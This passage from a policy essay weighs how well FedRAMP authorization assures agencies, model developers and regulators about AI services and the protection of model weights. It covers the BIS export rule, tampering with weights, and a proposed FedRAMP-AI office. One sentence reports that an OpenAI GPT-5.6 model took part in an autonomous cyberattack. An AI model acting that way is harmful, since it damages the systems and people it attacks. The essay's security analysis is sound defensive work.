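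A smaller set of facts is public. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* require a provider to publish a list of its specific services with their security categories, an overview of its documentation, and instructions for accessing its trust centre, the website where it keeps the rest. A developer can at least use the list to check whether the certificate covers the storage service it plans to rent.

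An authorization package describes how the service works and where it is weak, so a provider that showed it to anyone who asked would be helping attackers. A refusal to share it is therefore only mild evidence of a problem. A provider that wants the business can still offer a supervised reading, or a call with the assessor, without handing over any files.

### An agency buying an AI service

An agency mostly wants to know whether its own information will be safe, and FedRAMP designed the assessment to answer that question. A certificate at a suitable class, plus a careful reading of the package, is a reasonable basis for the decision. Under the FedRAMP rules for agencies, the agency must also review the provider's secure configuration guide and set the relevant options. It should also consider the outside services the provider uses and read each later report on changes.

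Tampering with the weights threatens the agency more directly than theft does. The agency should therefore ask who can replace the weights on the servers that answer its queries, and how the provider checks that the files loaded there are the ones it tested. The provider could compare a digital fingerprint of the loaded files with one it recorded after testing.

If the package doesn't answer this, the agency can require new material only if its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. It needs the same finding to insist on Rev5 rather than 20x. An agency that will use the model in military or intelligence work should be able to show such a need easily, while one that wants help summarizing public comments probably couldn't and wouldn't have to.

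A certificate also isn't evidence of how the model behaves. Kelley reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available through the company's authorized service weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. The agency needs separate evidence about the model's behavior, such as evaluations, and it needs limits on what the model can do in the agency's systems.

### A developer choosing where to store weights

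A developer can use the authorization to shortlist hosts. Any large cloud company that sells to the US government has strong reasons to seek one, so such a company would have to explain why it lacked one. But once every host on the shortlist has a High (Class D) certificate, the certificate can't help the developer choose among them.

The choice then depends on evidence about how well the host protects the weights themselves. The developer needs to see which programs and people could read its files, from which countries, and whether the host would notice someone copying them. It also needs a test that starts from a stolen administrator's account and is run by a firm the developer pays itself.

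Such a test is cheap compared with the weights it helps protect. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion, and the chance of theft is 5% a year at one host and 3% at another. Choosing the safer host saves $20 million a year on average. A $500,000 test with only a one in ten chance of changing the developer's choice from the worse host to the better one is therefore worth $2 million on average in the first year. These figures are invented, but for a frontier model the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot.

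The developer also needs the same evidence about every copy it keeps in its own buildings.

### A regulator considering a legal minimum

The US government has written FedRAMP High into a rule about protecting weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controlled exports of advanced chips and the most capable models. BIS reasoned that sending a model abroad raises the risk of theft, even when it goes to an ally, but that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve customers there. It therefore wanted the weights to leave the country only under "stringent security conditions".

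The controls apply to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The detailed security conditions apply to companies that BIS approves as "validated end users", which can then build large AI data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment of chips. These conditions don't cover a developer that keeps its weights in its home country and never seeks this status.

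BIS required more than a FedRAMP certificate. The data centres must meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High and nine more controls from the NIST catalogue, including round-the-clock guards and test attempts to break into the building. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor that has already completed a High assessment must confirm this every year. BIS also tried to fill several of the gaps that make High a poor standard for weights.

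| Gap in FedRAMP High | What the export rule requires |
|---|---|
| The level depends on harm to agencies | Treat weights as High for confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| The level ignores who the attacker is | Analyse the adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunity |
| Weights can share machines with other customers' data | Store weights on devices that no other organization uses |
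| No cap on outgoing data | Monitor and limit the output rate of every interface that could expose the weights |
| No company-wide insider-threat programme | Run one, and vet everyone with unescorted access |
| No two-person approval for copying weights | Not mentioned |
| No encryption while the model is running | Not mentioned |
| The provider pays the assessor | No change |

The security conditions also incorporate a National Security Agency guide to deploying AI systems, so the rule may require somewhat more than its text states.

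Under the output limit, if someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less at its normal output rate, the company may offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface that it has secured against extraction. Extracting a two-terabyte model in six months would require an output of about 127,000 bytes, or roughly 21,000 words, a second. A busy chat service would exceed that rate, so its operator would have to restrict access in this way.

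Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, because Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, eight months before companies had to meet these security conditions. In May 2026 GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded that the export rule remains legally in effect, although Commerce still wasn't enforcing it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a related final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The security conditions were still in the regulations in late August, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

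A different proposal would extend FedRAMP itself. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible "FedRAMP-AI" office that would authorize developers as well as the clouds that run their models. The paper notes that agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved clouds, even though the full set of controls does not apply to the developers' internal systems. The plan would close that gap for companies that sell to the government by applying requirements taken from RAND's security levels.

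| Proposed level | Data the model would handle | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law-enforcement or infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

This is far more demanding than today's FedRAMP, but it still ties the required protection to the government's data. A developer whose model handled only personnel records would need SL3 at most, even if a rival state wanted that model more than any other. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top level. If that is still true, no model could qualify for Top Secret work.

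Mitch and colleagues rate the plan's security benefit as medium. They rate a mandatory regime higher, because it would cover every developer above a threshold of computing power and could send government testers to attack those developers' systems. They also expect it to cost the industry more. The ratings are judgements based on interviews and a comparison of seven existing compliance regimes, so they don't measure how either plan would perform.

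The best reason to use FedRAMP High as a minimum is that it already exists. Its controls are public, trained assessors know how to check them, and many large clouds meet them. A regulator starting from nothing might spend years writing a standard while developers protected their weights with weak passwords. If the law required a developer without basic security to apply High to every system holding weights, those weights would become much harder to steal.

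The strongest objection is that developers could then treat the minimum as the goal, as FedRAMP found that providers did with its own fixed values. Mitch and colleagues warn of a similar "checklist mentality" under government-led programmes. An executive who has just paid for a High assessment may also struggle to see why the security team wants a second large budget for protections the law doesn't mention.

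A legal minimum also makes the certificate less informative, even if it makes companies safer. In the invented example of basic safeguards, suppose the law leads more companies to adopt them, raising the prior from 60% to 80%. Every good company now gets certified, but so do 30% of the bad ones, because they can no longer stay in business without a certificate and look for a lenient assessor. The ratio falls from 10 to 3.3, and the posterior is 93%, almost the same as before. Customers would be right to feel confident, but mainly because the law had improved the industry.

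A law tied to another agency's programme can also become outdated or looser when that agency changes the programme. The 2025 export rule refers to "FedRAMP High" and "3PAOs", and FedRAMP replaced both terms in 2026. In June it also removed most of the values it had set inside the controls, so a law that cited the current version would have become looser without any decision by the regulator. A regulator can avoid this by citing a dated list of controls and writing its own values for the ones that matter most.

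On balance, the High baseline is a sensible list of controls to start from when setting a legal minimum, but it is not enough on its own. The export rule is a better model than only requiring a certificate, because it explicitly covers model weights and adds measures designed to protect them. Under that rule, however, developers would still choose and pay their assessors. A regulator could assign assessors at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests, as researchers did in Gujarat.

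Before setting the minimum, the regulator needs to know how often assessors miss serious failures, how much the extra measures cost developers of different sizes, and how much harder the measures make theft. It could get initial answers from a trial with a few volunteer developers. Government red teams would attack each developer's systems before and after it adopted the measures, and each developer would report what it spent.
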